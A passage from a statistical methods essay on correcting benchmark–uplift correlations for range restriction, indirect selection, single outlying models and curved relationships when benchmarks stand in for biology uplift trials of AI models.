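The order of the corrections for noise and range determines which reliability to use. In Brown and colleagues' example, the correlation is 0.30, the reliability among the people selected is 0.60, and the standard deviation has halved. Correcting for noise first and range second gives 0.64. Correcting for range first requires the reliability in the reference population, which is higher because a wider range adds real differences without adding noise. Using 0.60 instead would inflate the result to 0.69.

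There is no reason to correct for noise in the proxy as well. Developers will make decisions using the noisy benchmark scores, so they need to know the validity of those scores.

### What has to be true

Case II is exact under three conditions: researchers selected the anchors on the proxy alone, the average outcome rises in a straight line with the proxy, and the scatter around the line is the same at every score.

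Very few anchor sets were selected directly on the proxy score alone, as Case II requires. Hong and colleagues come closest because they picked models for their benchmark scores, but they used several biology benchmarks and chose from the latest models of three companies. Carretta and Ree list selection on more than one variable among the situations where Case II is inappropriate. An analyst could partly fix this by combining the benchmarks into one score that reproduces the researchers' choice, and validating that score instead of the VCT alone. The combined score would still leave out release date and developer. Le and Schmidt describe purely direct selection as rare in hiring too, and warn that applying Case II to other kinds of selection usually leaves the correlation too low.

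The correction assumes a straight line and constant scatter across the whole reference population, including the part with no anchors. These assumptions can't be tested there with only ten strong models. Both are doubtful for uplift, because models too weak to help anyone should all have an uplift of about zero. The line would then flatten at the bottom, which a later section covers, and the scatter would shrink. Smaller scatter among weak models would by itself make the corrected correlation too low, but a flattening line can have the opposite effect, and an analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel.

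Epoch AI did not correct its correlations between benchmarks for range restriction. It used rank correlations because it expected the relationships to be curved, and Case II is a formula for Pearson correlations, so a correction would have required a different method.

### AI models have no applicant pool

In personnel selection, the reference population is usually the people who applied. The employer can compute the standard deviation of their test scores from the application file. This pool is a reasonable default, though people can argue about who else might have applied.

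No such file exists for AI models. Someone has to decide whether GPT-4, released in March 2023, still belongs in the pool, and whether three updates of the same model count as one model or three. Developers also often release a model in several sizes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, came in six, ranging from about half a billion parameters to 32 billion. Counting all six instead of only the largest adds five weaker models to the pool and widens the spread. Either choice is defensible, and neither has anything to do with how well the benchmark predicts uplift.

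A published leaderboard cannot replace an applicant file, because its operators chose which models to include for their own reasons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability, is probably the most convenient list to use. Epoch AI tries to cover as many models as possible but concentrates on those that might be at the frontier, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each. Most of the small and modified models that people download will never meet that requirement. The data behind Epoch AI's latest ECI trend analysis also exclude models released before 2023.

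### A worked example on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Suppose several uplift trials, each with a different model, gave a correlation of 0.30 between ECI and uplift, and the anchors' ECI scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is invented, but the standard deviation is realistic. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study had access to five models (o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5) whose ECI scores have a standard deviation of about 2.7.

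Epoch AI sets the scale of the index arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect the correction, because U is a ratio of two standard deviations and the units cancel.

The standard deviations in the table come from the scores Epoch AI published with its trend analysis, using data from 1 September 2026. Record-setting models, starting with GPT-4, are those that had the highest score of any model when they came out.

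| Reference population | Models | Standard deviation | U | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models of 2026 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| All models of 2026 | 58 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| Record-setting models since January 2025 | 11 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| All models since January 2025 | 118 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.77 |
| Record-setting models since GPT-4 | 18 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.89 |
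| All models in the table | 230 | 21.2 | 10.6 | 0.96 |

Depending on the pool, the same invented trials give a corrected correlation of anything from 0.41 to 0.96. The index would account for about a sixth of the variance in uplift in the narrowest pool and more than nine tenths in the widest. An analyst could make the index look good without changing any trial results, by adding old 7-billion-parameter models to the pool.

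If the assumptions hold, all of these figures are correct, and they describe the same line and the same scatter around it. A correlation of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 2 points imply that a difference of 6.4 points on the index changes the expected outcome by one standard deviation of the scatter, and this holds in every row. The rows differ only in how often two models from the pool are 6.4 points apart, which is common among all 230 models and impossible among the four record-setters of 2026, whose scores run from 156.2 to 162.5.

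The result is also sensitive to the anchors' standard deviation. If it were 3 points instead of 2, the corrected correlation would fall from 0.89 to 0.80 for record-setting models since GPT-4, and from 0.69 to 0.53 for those since January 2025. One point is not much on this index. Epoch AI fits the scores of all models together, so a model's score can move when new results come in, even if it hasn't been retested. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's table and 152.6 in the September edition. A two-point shift in one of the five anchors' scores could noticeably change their standard deviation. Both standard deviations should at least come from the same edition.

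The reference population also keeps changing. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Adding these two to the record-setting models since January 2025 raises the standard deviation from 6.0 to 8.5 and the corrected correlation from 0.69 to 0.80. The proxy would appear to have become more valid within about ten weeks, without any new evidence about uplift. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different editions. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, also describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index.

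An analyst can avoid some of this by fixing the pool, with a closing date, before calculating anything. That prevents them from choosing a pool because it gives a flattering number, but the right pool still depends on what they intend to claim.

### Matching the pool to the claim

**Ranking all models.** A government institute might use a benchmark to decide which of several hundred models deserve closer testing. A wide pool is appropriate for this, and a corrected correlation of 0.96 could fairly describe how well the index would work. But much of that figure comes from easy comparisons. The weakest model in Epoch AI's table, a 7-billion-parameter version of StableLM from April 2023, scores 54, and it is obviously less dangerous than Claude Fable 5. If the institute will never test models from 2023, it should leave them out of the pool. It should then run the benchmark on a sample of the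 small and modified models that it does plan to test, because Epoch AI's table doesn't include them, and add the results to the pool. This is one of the few cases where something like an applicant file could exist, because the institute could keep a list of every model it screens.

If a developer runs one uplift trial a year and relies on benchmarks in between, the pool should cover about a year of releases. For a company that releases only flagship models, the models that set records in 2026 are a reasonable stand-in, and the corrected correlation is 0.41. If scores and outcomes were normally distributed, the index would rank two such models correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 91% for two models from the whole table. A company that also releases small, cheap models could justify using all 58 models from 2026, which gives a correlation of 0.64. Neither company could justify a pool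 that goes back to GPT-4. It would be seriously misleading to quote 0.89 as evidence that the index can detect a small increase in danger from one flagship to the next.

This use is also difficult because the next release will probably score higher than any anchor, so the line has to stay straight above the anchors as well as below them. Future releases matter most for this use, and no list of existing models can include them.

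In an inability argument, the models that need clearing are new ones that are weaker than the frontier. This doesn't necessarily call for a pool of every model below the frontier, because most of the weakest models in the table are old, and no developer is going to write a safety case for a model from 2023 that its customers have stopped using.

New models of this kind are still fairly capable. Of the 58 models from 2026 in Epoch AI's table, 56 score higher than Claude Opus 4, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. The other two, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5, score less than a point below it. Even OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scores 146.3, about the same as the average of the five anchors above. Today's small models are therefore roughly where the frontier was in mid-2025 in general capability. The list probably overstates this, because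 strong models are more likely to be on it, but those are also the models most likely to need a safety case. The pool of all 2026 models therefore suits an inability argument better than the full table does.

Any of these pools could also be wrong for a model trained specifically on biological data. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. Adding such a model to the reference population would not fix this, because the model would lie far from the line that fits the others.

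Even with the right pool, a correlation describes how well the proxy sorts a group of models, whereas the developer wants to show that a single model is safe. Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4, which is 3.7 points below the average of the five mid-2025 anchors. At the invented rate of 6.4 points per standard deviation of scatter, its expected uplift is only 0.6 of a standard deviation lower than theirs, so it could easily help novices more than some of them did. Citing the whole table and a corrected correlation of 0.96 would bring the developer no closer to showing that the model is safe.

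## Correcting when the anchors were chosen on something else

Research teams usually choose anchor models at least partly for their release date, general capability, ease of access or suspected danger. Psychologists call this indirect selection. Release date, capability and suspected danger all tend to rise with benchmark scores, so the anchors still span a narrow range of the proxy, but Case II is the wrong correction because it assumes selection on the proxy itself. Selecting by access alone would do less harm, because a selection variable unrelated to the proxy and the outcome doesn't narrow the range of either. But developers withdraw old models, so selecting by access partly means selecting by date.

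### How strongly release date selects

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests. The main analysis used 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the same model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. Zhu reduced the twelve scores to three underlying factors. The first explained about three quarters of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variance in this first factor, with an R² of 0.505 for an S-shaped curve and 0.477 for a straight line (a correlation of 0.69). Zhu limits the claim to these 96 frontier entries, and date would probably explain more of the variance in a list that went back further.

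Selection by release date alone can't explain the narrowest anchor sets. If researchers picked only models released on a single day, those models would keep √(1 − 0.477), or 72%, of the original standard deviation of the first factor. The three Claude models in the first worked example had about 35% of the assumed spread of VCT scores. A set that narrow also reflects a preference for strong models and, in this example, for one developer's models.

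### Case III, for one recorded selection variable

Thorndike's Case III gives the right correction if researchers selected models on one variable and recorded it. Suppose that variable, z, is release date. Choosing models by date doesn't change the average proxy score or average outcome at any given date, or how models scatter around those averages.

Proxy and outcome can vary together for two reasons. Both may rise with date, which matters more when the dates are more spread out. A model that scores higher than others of the same date may also provide more uplift than they do, and the range of dates doesn't affect this. Adding the two contributions and dividing by the standard deviations gives

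ρ_xy = [r_xy + r_xz r_yz (U_z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz²(U_z² − 1)] × [1 + r_yz²(U_z² − 1)]}

Among the anchors, r_xy is the correlation between proxy and outcome, r_xz is the correlation between proxy and date, and r_yz is the correlation between outcome and date. U_z is the standard deviation of the dates in the reference population divided by their standard deviation among the anchors.

Suppose release dates have a standard deviation of three months among the anchors and ten months in the reference population. Then U_z is 3.33, and U_z² − 1 is 10.1. Among the anchors, the proxy correlates at 0.2 with the outcome and at 0.5 with release date, and the outcome correlates at 0.4 with release date. The numerator is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10.1 = 2.22, and the denominator is √(3.53 × 2.62) = 3.04, so the corrected correlation is 0.73.

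The wider range of dates makes the proxy's standard deviation √3.53 = 1.88 times as large in the reference population as among the anchors. With this value of U, Case II raises the correlation from 0.2 to only 0.36. This is too low because Case II requires the slope to be the same in both groups, and selection on date has changed it. In units of the anchors' standard deviations, the slope is 0.20 among the anchors and 2.22 / 3.53 = 0.63 in the reference population. A developer can count on the anchors' slope being right on average under direct selection, but it may be wrong under indirect selection.

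The corrected correlation of 0.73 arises entirely because both the proxy and the outcome rise over time. Among the anchors, the correlation of 0.2 is exactly the product of their correlations with release date (0.5 × 0.4), so models released at the same time show no relation between proxy and outcome. In the reference population, release date would correlate at 0.82 with the outcome, so a developer could predict uplift better from release date than from the benchmark. But release date would be no use in an inability argument for a small, new model.

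An analyst can check for this by calculating the correlation between proxy and outcome with date held constant (the partial correlation). Choosing anchors by date doesn't change the partial correlation, so it needs no correction, although ten anchors will give only a rough estimate.

Zhu's results suggest that benchmark scores are more informative than a model's release date. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on each of four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, without using that benchmark. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variance, while the average score on the other benchmarks explained 77%. The outcomes were still benchmark scores, though, and the result may not hold for uplift.

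The right correction can also lower the correlation. Suppose newer models are no more helpful to novices than older ones, because developers strengthened the safeguards as capability rose. Among the anchors, the outcome might then have no correlation with date, while the proxy correlates at 0.4 with the outcome and at 0.5 with date. With the same U_z of 3.33, Case III lowers the proxy's correlation with the outcome to 0.21, whereas Case II raises it to 0.63. Psychologists' usual warning that Case II corrects too little therefore holds only if selection moves the proxy and the outcome in the same direction. That assumption is reasonable for job applicants, but not for AI models whose safeguards change from year to year.

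### Lawley's method, for several selection variables

An analyst can use public data to partly check whether date was the only selection variable. In the first example, Case III implies that the proxy and release date correlate at 0.89 in the reference population. The analyst can calculate the actual correlation from those models' published scores and release dates. If it were 0.69, as for Zhu's first factor, the researchers probably also selected on something else.

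The statistician D. N. Lawley published a correction for several selection variables in 1943. Suppose researchers chose models by both proxy score and date. The analyst first fits an equation to the anchors that predicts the outcome from both variables:

outcome = a + b_x × proxy + b_z × date + scatter

Selection on the proxy and date doesn't change these two slopes or the scatter. The analyst then takes the standard deviations of the proxy and date in the reference population, s_x and s_z, and the correlation between them, ρ_xz. The correlation between proxy and outcome is

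ρ_xy = (b_x s_x + b_z s_z ρ_xz) / s_y

where s_y² = b_x² s_x² + b_z² s_z² + 2 b_x b_z s_x s_z ρ_xz + s_e², and s_e is the standard deviation of the scatter.

In the first example, b_x is zero because the proxy doesn't help predict the outcome once date is known, and b_z is 0.4. In units of the anchors' standard deviations, s_z is 3.33 and s_e² is 0.84, so s_y is 1.62. If the proxy and date correlate at 0.69, the corrected correlation is 0.4 × 3.33 × 0.69 / 1.62 = 0.57. Assuming that date was the only selection variable gave 0.73.

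Lawley's general version does the same with any number of variables, using covariance matrices, which show how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies it to medical students whom universities had selected on both school grades and admission test scores. The researchers used the matrix for all applicants to correct the figures for those who enrolled.

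Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) say in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* that researchers outside military testing rarely have this information. AI researchers are better placed in one respect, because anyone can look up release dates and benchmark scores for models that nobody has used in a trial. But they still have to estimate the slopes from the anchors. With ten models, estimating slopes for date, general capability and a biology benchmark leaves only six degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, and the three predictors are strongly correlated.

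These formulas, like Case II, require linear relationships and constant scatter around the line. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, noted that earlier research had examined failures of the selection and linearity assumptions separately, although both are likely to fail in practice. Both are likely to fail in anchor sets of AI models.

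### Case IV, for a selection variable nobody recorded

Employers often select people on interviews, references and general impressions that nobody scores. Hunter and colleagues developed Case IV for such situations. It requires the correlation in the restricted sample, the restriction ratio of the proxy, and the reliabilities of the proxy and the outcome, but no information about the selection variable.

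Their starting point is that people who haven't looked at a test score can't select on the random error in it. Indirect selection narrows the range of true ability but leaves the error as large as before, so the restriction ratio of the observed scores understates how severe the restriction is. If R is the proxy's reliability in the reference population, the restriction ratio for error-free scores is

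u_T = √{[u_x² − (1 − R)] / R}

In the first example, u_x is 1/1.88, or 0.53. Suppose R is 0.90 and the analyst has already corrected for noise in the outcome. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The restriction ratio for error-free scores, u_T, is 0.45.
2. The proxy's reliability among the anchors is 1 − (1 − R)/u_x² = 0.65, because the same amount of error now accompanies smaller real differences.
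3. Dividing 0.2 by √0.65 removes the error in the proxy and gives 0.25.
4. Applying Case II with U = 1/u_T gives 0.49.
5. Multiplying by √0.90 puts the error back, since developers will use real scores, and gives 0.47.

Case IV's estimate is closer to the correct 0.73 than Case II's 0.36, but still much too low. Case IV requires the selection variable to affect the outcome only through the ability that the proxy measures, and in the example date is related to the outcome in other ways. The same is likely true of uplift, because a newer model may explain procedures more clearly or keep track of a longer conversation without knowing any more virology.

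Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Case IV, generally corrects too little when this assumption fails, but argue that it is still more accurate than Case II. Le and Schmidt calculated the error of both methods across a range of assumed correlations, and their results supported this claim. The difference between the methods can be large. In a US Employment Service database of 425 studies, Case IV raised the estimated validity of a general ability test from 0.54 to 0.66.

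*Revisiting Case IV* (2013) disputes how far this reassurance goes. It argues that earlier simulations missed the full extent of the bias, and that the assumption may be hard to meet and is untestable. Testing it would require the selection variable, which nobody recorded.

For AI models, the effect may also run in the opposite direction. In the example with stronger safeguards, where the correct answer is 0.21, Case IV gives 0.75 and Case II gives 0.63. Case IV is less accurate here because it corrects more strongly in the wrong direction. Before using Case IV, a developer would have to argue that newer models don't provide less uplift than their scores suggest. The argument would be easier for trials with the safeguards switched off.

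### Case V, which needs the spread of the outcome

Case V drops Case IV's assumption but requires the restriction ratio of the outcome, u_y, as well as that of the proxy. Without measurement error, the formula is

ρ_xy = r u_x u_y + √[(1 − u_x²)(1 − u_y²)]

The second term is positive if the selection variable is related to the proxy and the outcome in the same direction, and negative if the directions differ, so the analyst has to know whether they match. In the first example, u_x is 0.53 and u_y is 0.62, which gives 0.07 + 0.67, or 0.73. This is the same answer as Case III gives, but the formula doesn't use release dates.

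Le, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Correction for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis Revisited*, report that Case V is almost always more accurate than the alternatives, particularly Case IV. *Indirect Selection*, an online textbook chapter, gives an example with real data where Case V doesn't come closest, using the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. SAT mathematics scores correlated at 0.61 with ACT scores in the full sample and at 0.49 among people who scored above 600 on the verbal part of the SAT. Case V raised the 0.49 to 0.69, while a correction based only on the range of the mathematics scores gave 0.57, which is closer to the full-sample correlation.

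Case V is hard to apply to uplift because calculating u_y requires the standard deviation of uplift across the whole reference population, including all the models that nobody ran a trial on because they were too weak. A researcher with enough trials to estimate that standard deviation could calculate the correlation directly and wouldn't need Case V.

Guessing u_y doesn't help much, because the corrected correlation is very sensitive to it. With r and u_x as in the example, the corrected correlation is 0.79 if u_y is 0.50, 0.59 if it is 0.80, and 0.37 if it is 0.95. Alexander, Hanges and Alliger, in *Correcting for Restriction of Range in Both X and Y*, describe how to estimate the missing standard deviations from the restricted sample. Any such method infers the missing part of a distribution from the shape of the rest, and ten models are too few to establish that shape.

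Case V is better suited to comparing two benchmarks. *Not Restricted to Selection Research* makes the equivalent point about psychology, where researchers who correlate two predictors often know the unrestricted range of both. Someone correcting Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks could find both restriction ratios if enough models had scores on both benchmarks.

### Which inputs exist for AI models

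Psychologists sometimes treat range restriction as a missing-data problem, as in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. This approach depends on whether researchers know the variable that determined which outcomes are missing. For AI models, some of the variables that may have determined this are public, but others haven't been quantified.

| Input | Correction that uses it | Availability for AI models |
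|---|---|---|
| Spread of proxy scores in the reference population | Cases II, IV and V | Public, once someone has fixed the population |
| Reliability of the proxy | Case IV | Anyone with access to the models can estimate it by repeating the benchmark |
| Release dates | Case III, Lawley | Public |
| General capability scores | Case III, Lawley | Public for most well-known models |
| Parameter counts | Case III, Lawley | Mostly unpublished for frontier models |
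| Training compute | Case III, Lawley | Zhu had figures for only 58 models |
| Suspected danger, ease of access | Case III, Lawley | Nobody publishes these as numbers |
| A separate outcome for each anchor | All | Three Claude models in the largest named group |
| Spread of uplift in the reference population | Case V | Unknown |

A team planning an uplift trial could supply one of the missing items by writing down which models it considered, how it rated each one and why it chose the one it did. If the choice will rest on an expert's concern, the expert could first rate all the candidates on a ten-point scale. Case III or Lawley's method could then use suspected danger as a variable. Recording this would take an afternoon, but nobody can reconstruct the ratings reliably once the trial results are known.

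The missing outcomes are a much harder problem. Case III needs the correlation between outcome and release date among the anchors, which would come from the same few trials as the correlation that Case III is supposed to correct.

### How selection can reverse a sign

Indirect selection can also make a good proxy appear negatively correlated with the capability it stands for. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two tests with a correlation of 0.50 and kept only the half of people with the highest combined scores. The correlation fell to 0.05. When the tests were uncorrelated to begin with, it fell to −0.47.

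This happens because someone with a low score on one test gets in only with a very high score on the other. Among those selected, low scores on one test therefore go with high scores on the other.

Stricter selection makes the effect stronger. Running Case III backwards gives the correlation after selection:

r_xy = [ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz (1 − u_z²)] / √{[1 − ρ_xz²(1 − u_z²)] × [1 − ρ_yz²(1 − u_z²)]}

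If two tests correlate at 0.50, each correlates at 0.866 with their sum. Keeping the top 10% on the sum gives it a restriction ratio of 0.41, so 1 − u_z² is 0.83. The correlation among the selected cases is then (0.50 − 0.75 × 0.83) / (1 − 0.75 × 0.83), or about −0.33. The sign can change only if the product of the two tests' correlations with the selection variable is larger than the original correlation between the tests.

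Case II can't correct this, since it never changes a correlation's sign. Sackett and colleagues applied it to their correlation of 0.05 and got 0.07, while the correction for indirect selection recovered 0.50. When they weighted one test three times as much as the other, the correlation fell to 0.13, and when they weighted it ten times as much, to 0.25, so equal weights lowered the correlation most. Selecting in two steps lowered it far less. Dropping the lowest scorers on one test and then the lowest remaining scorers on the other left a correlation of 0.35, which Case II corrected to 0.48.

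Sackett and colleagues also found the effect in real admissions data from Belgium. About 30% of candidates for medical and dental school had passed on a composite of several tests. Among the 1,787 who passed and enrolled, scores on a science test and a cognitive ability test correlated at 0.13. Correcting for selection on the composite raised this to 0.46, while correcting for direct selection would have given 0.16.

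In the same data, cognitive ability correlated at −0.07 with the students' later grades in science courses, and the correction changed this to 0.16. This outcome couldn't have been part of the composite, because the grades didn't exist at admission. An analyst who used Case II would have got about −0.09 instead and concluded that cleverer students do slightly worse.

Safety teams can't select anchors on uplift itself, because nobody knows it before the trial. But a team might add a model's benchmark score to a danger rating from experts who had tried to get dangerous advice out of it, and run trials on the models with the highest totals. A model with a mediocre score would then be in the anchor set only if the experts had given it a high rating. If the ratings help predict uplift, the lower-scoring anchors will tend to provide more uplift than other models with the same scores, and the proxy's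 correlation with uplift will look weaker than it is or even have the wrong sign. Teams that want to use both kinds of information would do better to set a separate minimum for each.

### A reversal among language models

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compares scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, for models on Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. The rank correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.635 in a subset of 188 (95% interval −0.714 to −0.540).

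The subset consisted of all 188 models with publicly available results for the benchmarks' individual parts. Nobody chose them for their scores, but well-known models were over-represented. Six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks had clearly negative correlations in the subset, while all 15 had positive correlations in the full list.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. Large models tend to do better than small ones on both tests, which produces a positive correlation in a list that covers all sizes. The subset has a different mix of sizes, with 161 of its 188 models above 14 billion parameters. This would explain a lower correlation in the subset, but hardly such a strongly negative one. Holding size constant gives a correlation of +0.32 in the full list, based on the 3,502 models with known sizes, and −0.625 in the subset, which narrows the gap between the two correlations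 by only about a sixth. Sha and Zhao accept that something else must also affect the correlation within the subset, and suggest further selection effects or differences in how developers trained the models.

One possibility is that the anchor models were in effect selected on a composite score. If a model can become well known by being outstanding at either mathematics or reasoning, fame works like the sum of the two scores. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5 across 4,576 models, their correlation among the 188 models with the highest sums would be about −0.45. Such selection could explain much of the reversal, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and having detailed results available is a much looser criterion than being in the top 4%.

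Whatever its cause, this result is a warning for anchor studies. The subset had far more models than any set of uplift trials will have, yet its entire confidence interval, which was narrow, has the wrong sign for the full list. A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing models from the same source, but not for the difference between that source and the reference population. If MATH had been the proxy and MuSR the outcome that was expensive to measure, researchers with these 188 models would have concluded that a low MATH score was a reason for concern.

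### Choosing models for their expected uplift

Selection on suspected danger is especially awkward because suspicion is a forecast of the outcome. If the forecast depends only on the benchmark score, this is direct selection on the score, and the slope is unaffected. If the forecast also reflects other information about uplift, such as the experts' experience with the model, the slope will be wrong as well as the correlation.

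In the extreme case, researchers forecast uplift perfectly and so in effect select anchors on uplift itself. In the earlier virology example, the correlation is 0.80 and each 0.10 gained on the VCT goes with 1.07 fewer critical failures. If selection reduces the standard deviation of the outcome to 0.3 of its original value, the slope among the anchors drops to 0.23 fewer failures per 0.10. Adding more anchors chosen in the same way would make the estimated slope more precise but would not correct this bias.

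The bias arises because a low-scoring model gets into the anchor set only if it is unusually helpful for its score, while a high-scoring model doesn't have to be. The fitted line is therefore too flat and overstates the uplift from low-scoring models. In an inability argument this errs on the side of caution, since a developer would fail to clear some harmless models. But it could also lead researchers to discard a benchmark that works.

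The forecasters and biology experts surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a completion rate several times higher than Hong and colleagues observed. They may still be able to rank models correctly, because an error that is the same for every model doesn't change the order. The size of the bias depends on how well the forecasts rank models with the same benchmark score, and nobody has measured that.

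### One very weak model

Adding weak models makes the slope more precise, but a single one can make a proxy look much better than the evidence warrants. Suppose the VCT scores of nine strong anchors have a standard deviation of 0.045, their average critical failure counts have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the two are uncorrelated. If researchers add an old model that scores 0.225 below the others' average and whose users average 3.6 more critical failures, the correlation between VCT scores and failures avoided rises from zero to 0.61.

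Correcting for range restriction would make the problem worse. The standard deviation of the ten scores is 0.083, still well below the 0.15 assumed for the reference population, so the Case II correction raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.81. That would suggest an excellent proxy, even though nine of the ten trials provide no support for the benchmark.

The old model's result is consistent with the view that very low scores go with low uplift, which is what an inability argument needs. But the old model probably also has fewer parameters, a shorter context window and an earlier release date than the other nine, and any of these variables would show the same jump in correlation. The jump therefore can't show whether a virology benchmark tracks uplift better than a coding benchmark or the release date does.

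Range enhancement inflates the correlation under indirect selection too. *Indirect Selection* simulates a proxy and an outcome that correlate at 0.50 with each other and each correlate at 0.80 with a selection variable. Keeping only the cases more than one standard deviation above or below the mean of the selection variable raises the correlation between proxy and outcome to 0.74.

An analyst can detect the influence of a single weak model by leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the correlation. In the example with ten models, the correlation is zero without the old model. Several weak models would be better than one, especially if they differ in age and size. Recent small models with low biology scores would be the most informative, because release date could not explain a difference in uplift.

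## Ceilings, floors and curved relationships

All the corrections so far extend a straight line, with the same scatter around it, from the anchors to models that nobody has used in a trial. Uplift probably doesn't follow a straight line. People who use a model too weak to help should succeed about as often as the control group, and an even weaker model would make no further difference. With strong models, the success rate can't exceed 100%, and it may level off below that if the remaining failures come from poor manual technique, which a model can do little about.

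Between the floor and the ceiling, success may rise steeply because laboratory work has many steps. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. If a novice with a model gets each step right half the time, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. At 90% per step, 35% of attempts succeed, and at 99% per step, 90% do. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which they won't be quite, but it shows how a steady improvement in advice could produce a sudden improvement in results.

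### One curve, several corrected correlations

The following curve has this shape. The numbers are invented, but x is on roughly the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 150)/3))

About 3% of participants succeed with a model that scores 140 on the proxy, 50% with one that scores 150 and 97% with one that scores 160. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p)/3, where p is the success rate. The slope is 0.083 per point at 150 and 0.011 at 140 and 160, so one more point on the proxy raises the success rate about 7.5 times as much near 150 as near 140 or 160.

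Suppose the anchors' scores are spread evenly over seven points and the reference population's over 30, so U is 4.3. Outcomes scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows the results of applying Case II, the correction for anchors chosen on the proxy score.

| Anchors' scores | Reference population | Correlation among anchors | Corrected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
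| 136.5–143.5 (floor) | 135–165 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 146.5–153.5 (steep part) | 135–165 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 156.5–163.5 (ceiling) | 135–165 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 146.5–153.5 (steep part) | 123.5–153.5 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 136.5–143.5 (floor) | 113.5–143.5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

If the reference population covers the whole curve, anchors at either end make the proxy look much worse than it is, and anchors on the steep part make it look somewhat better.

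The fourth row is closest to an inability argument, where the anchors are the strongest models and the developer wants to clear weaker ones. Most of the weaker models are on the floor, where their scores give almost no information about how they differ in uplift. The correction assumes that the steep slope continues down to them, and gives a correlation of 0.96. The uncorrected 0.62 is almost exactly right, so the analyst would have done better not to correct it.

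In the last row, every model is at the floor and the actual correlation is close to zero. That would be good news for the developer, because none of these models helps anyone much. The validity coefficient is a poor summary in this case.

The direction of the error follows from a ratio that Gross and Fleischman call W:

W = (slope among anchors / slope in population) × (scatter in population / scatter among anchors)

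The slopes come from the best-fitting straight lines, and the scatter is measured around those lines. Case II multiplies the true signal-to-noise ratio by W, so the corrected correlation is too high when W is above 1 and too low when it is below 1. In the fourth row, the anchors have a slope of 0.078 per point and a scatter of 0.200, while the population has a slope of 0.021 and a scatter of 0.234, which makes W about 4.4.

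Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the correction can also be exact by chance for a curved relationship with unequal scatter, when the two parts of W cancel. But nobody can calculate W without the missing outcomes, so an analyst can only assume a shape for the relationship and work out the error it would cause. Holmes (1990), in *The robustness of the usual correction for restriction in range*, derived expressions for this error under several common shapes.

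Predictions for individual models are also wrong. The line through the floor anchors predicts that 23% of participants would succeed with a model that scores 155, while the curve gives 84%. A developer who relied on that line would badly underestimate its next release. The line through the ceiling anchors makes the more cautious error of overestimating, predicting 77% for a model that scores 145 when the curve gives 16%.

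### Scatter that shrinks at the ends

A constant scatter of 0.20 isn't realistic near the floor, because a success rate of 3% can't fall by 20 points. If the scatter came entirely from chance in trials of equal size, its standard deviation would be proportional to √(success × (1 − success)). A standard deviation of 0.20 in the middle of the curve would then shrink to 0.07 at a score of 140.

Less scatter raises the correlation among the floor anchors, which partly offsets the effect of the flat slope. In the first row of the table, the corrected correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.80 and the actual one from 0.87 to 0.93. In the fourth row, the corrected correlation stays at 0.96 while the actual one rises from 0.61 to 0.73. In both cases the error is smaller but still too large to ignore.

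Real scatter also includes differences between models that the proxy doesn't capture, and these could follow a different pattern. For example, models that barely help might all be alike, while moderately helpful models might differ in how well they explain things.

### When the test has run out of room

A narrow range of scores can also come from the test itself. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch together however much the models differ in ability. Scores also bunch together at the bottom of a multiple-choice test, where weak models all do about as well as guessing would.

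The restriction ratio looks the same whether researchers left out the weaker models or the test stopped separating the stronger ones. If researchers chose only strong models, the formula restores the spread that the test would show across the full set. If the test is saturated, the anchors' scores differ mainly because of a few odd questions and luck. Applying the formula scales up those differences as if they were smaller versions of the differences between weak and strong models.

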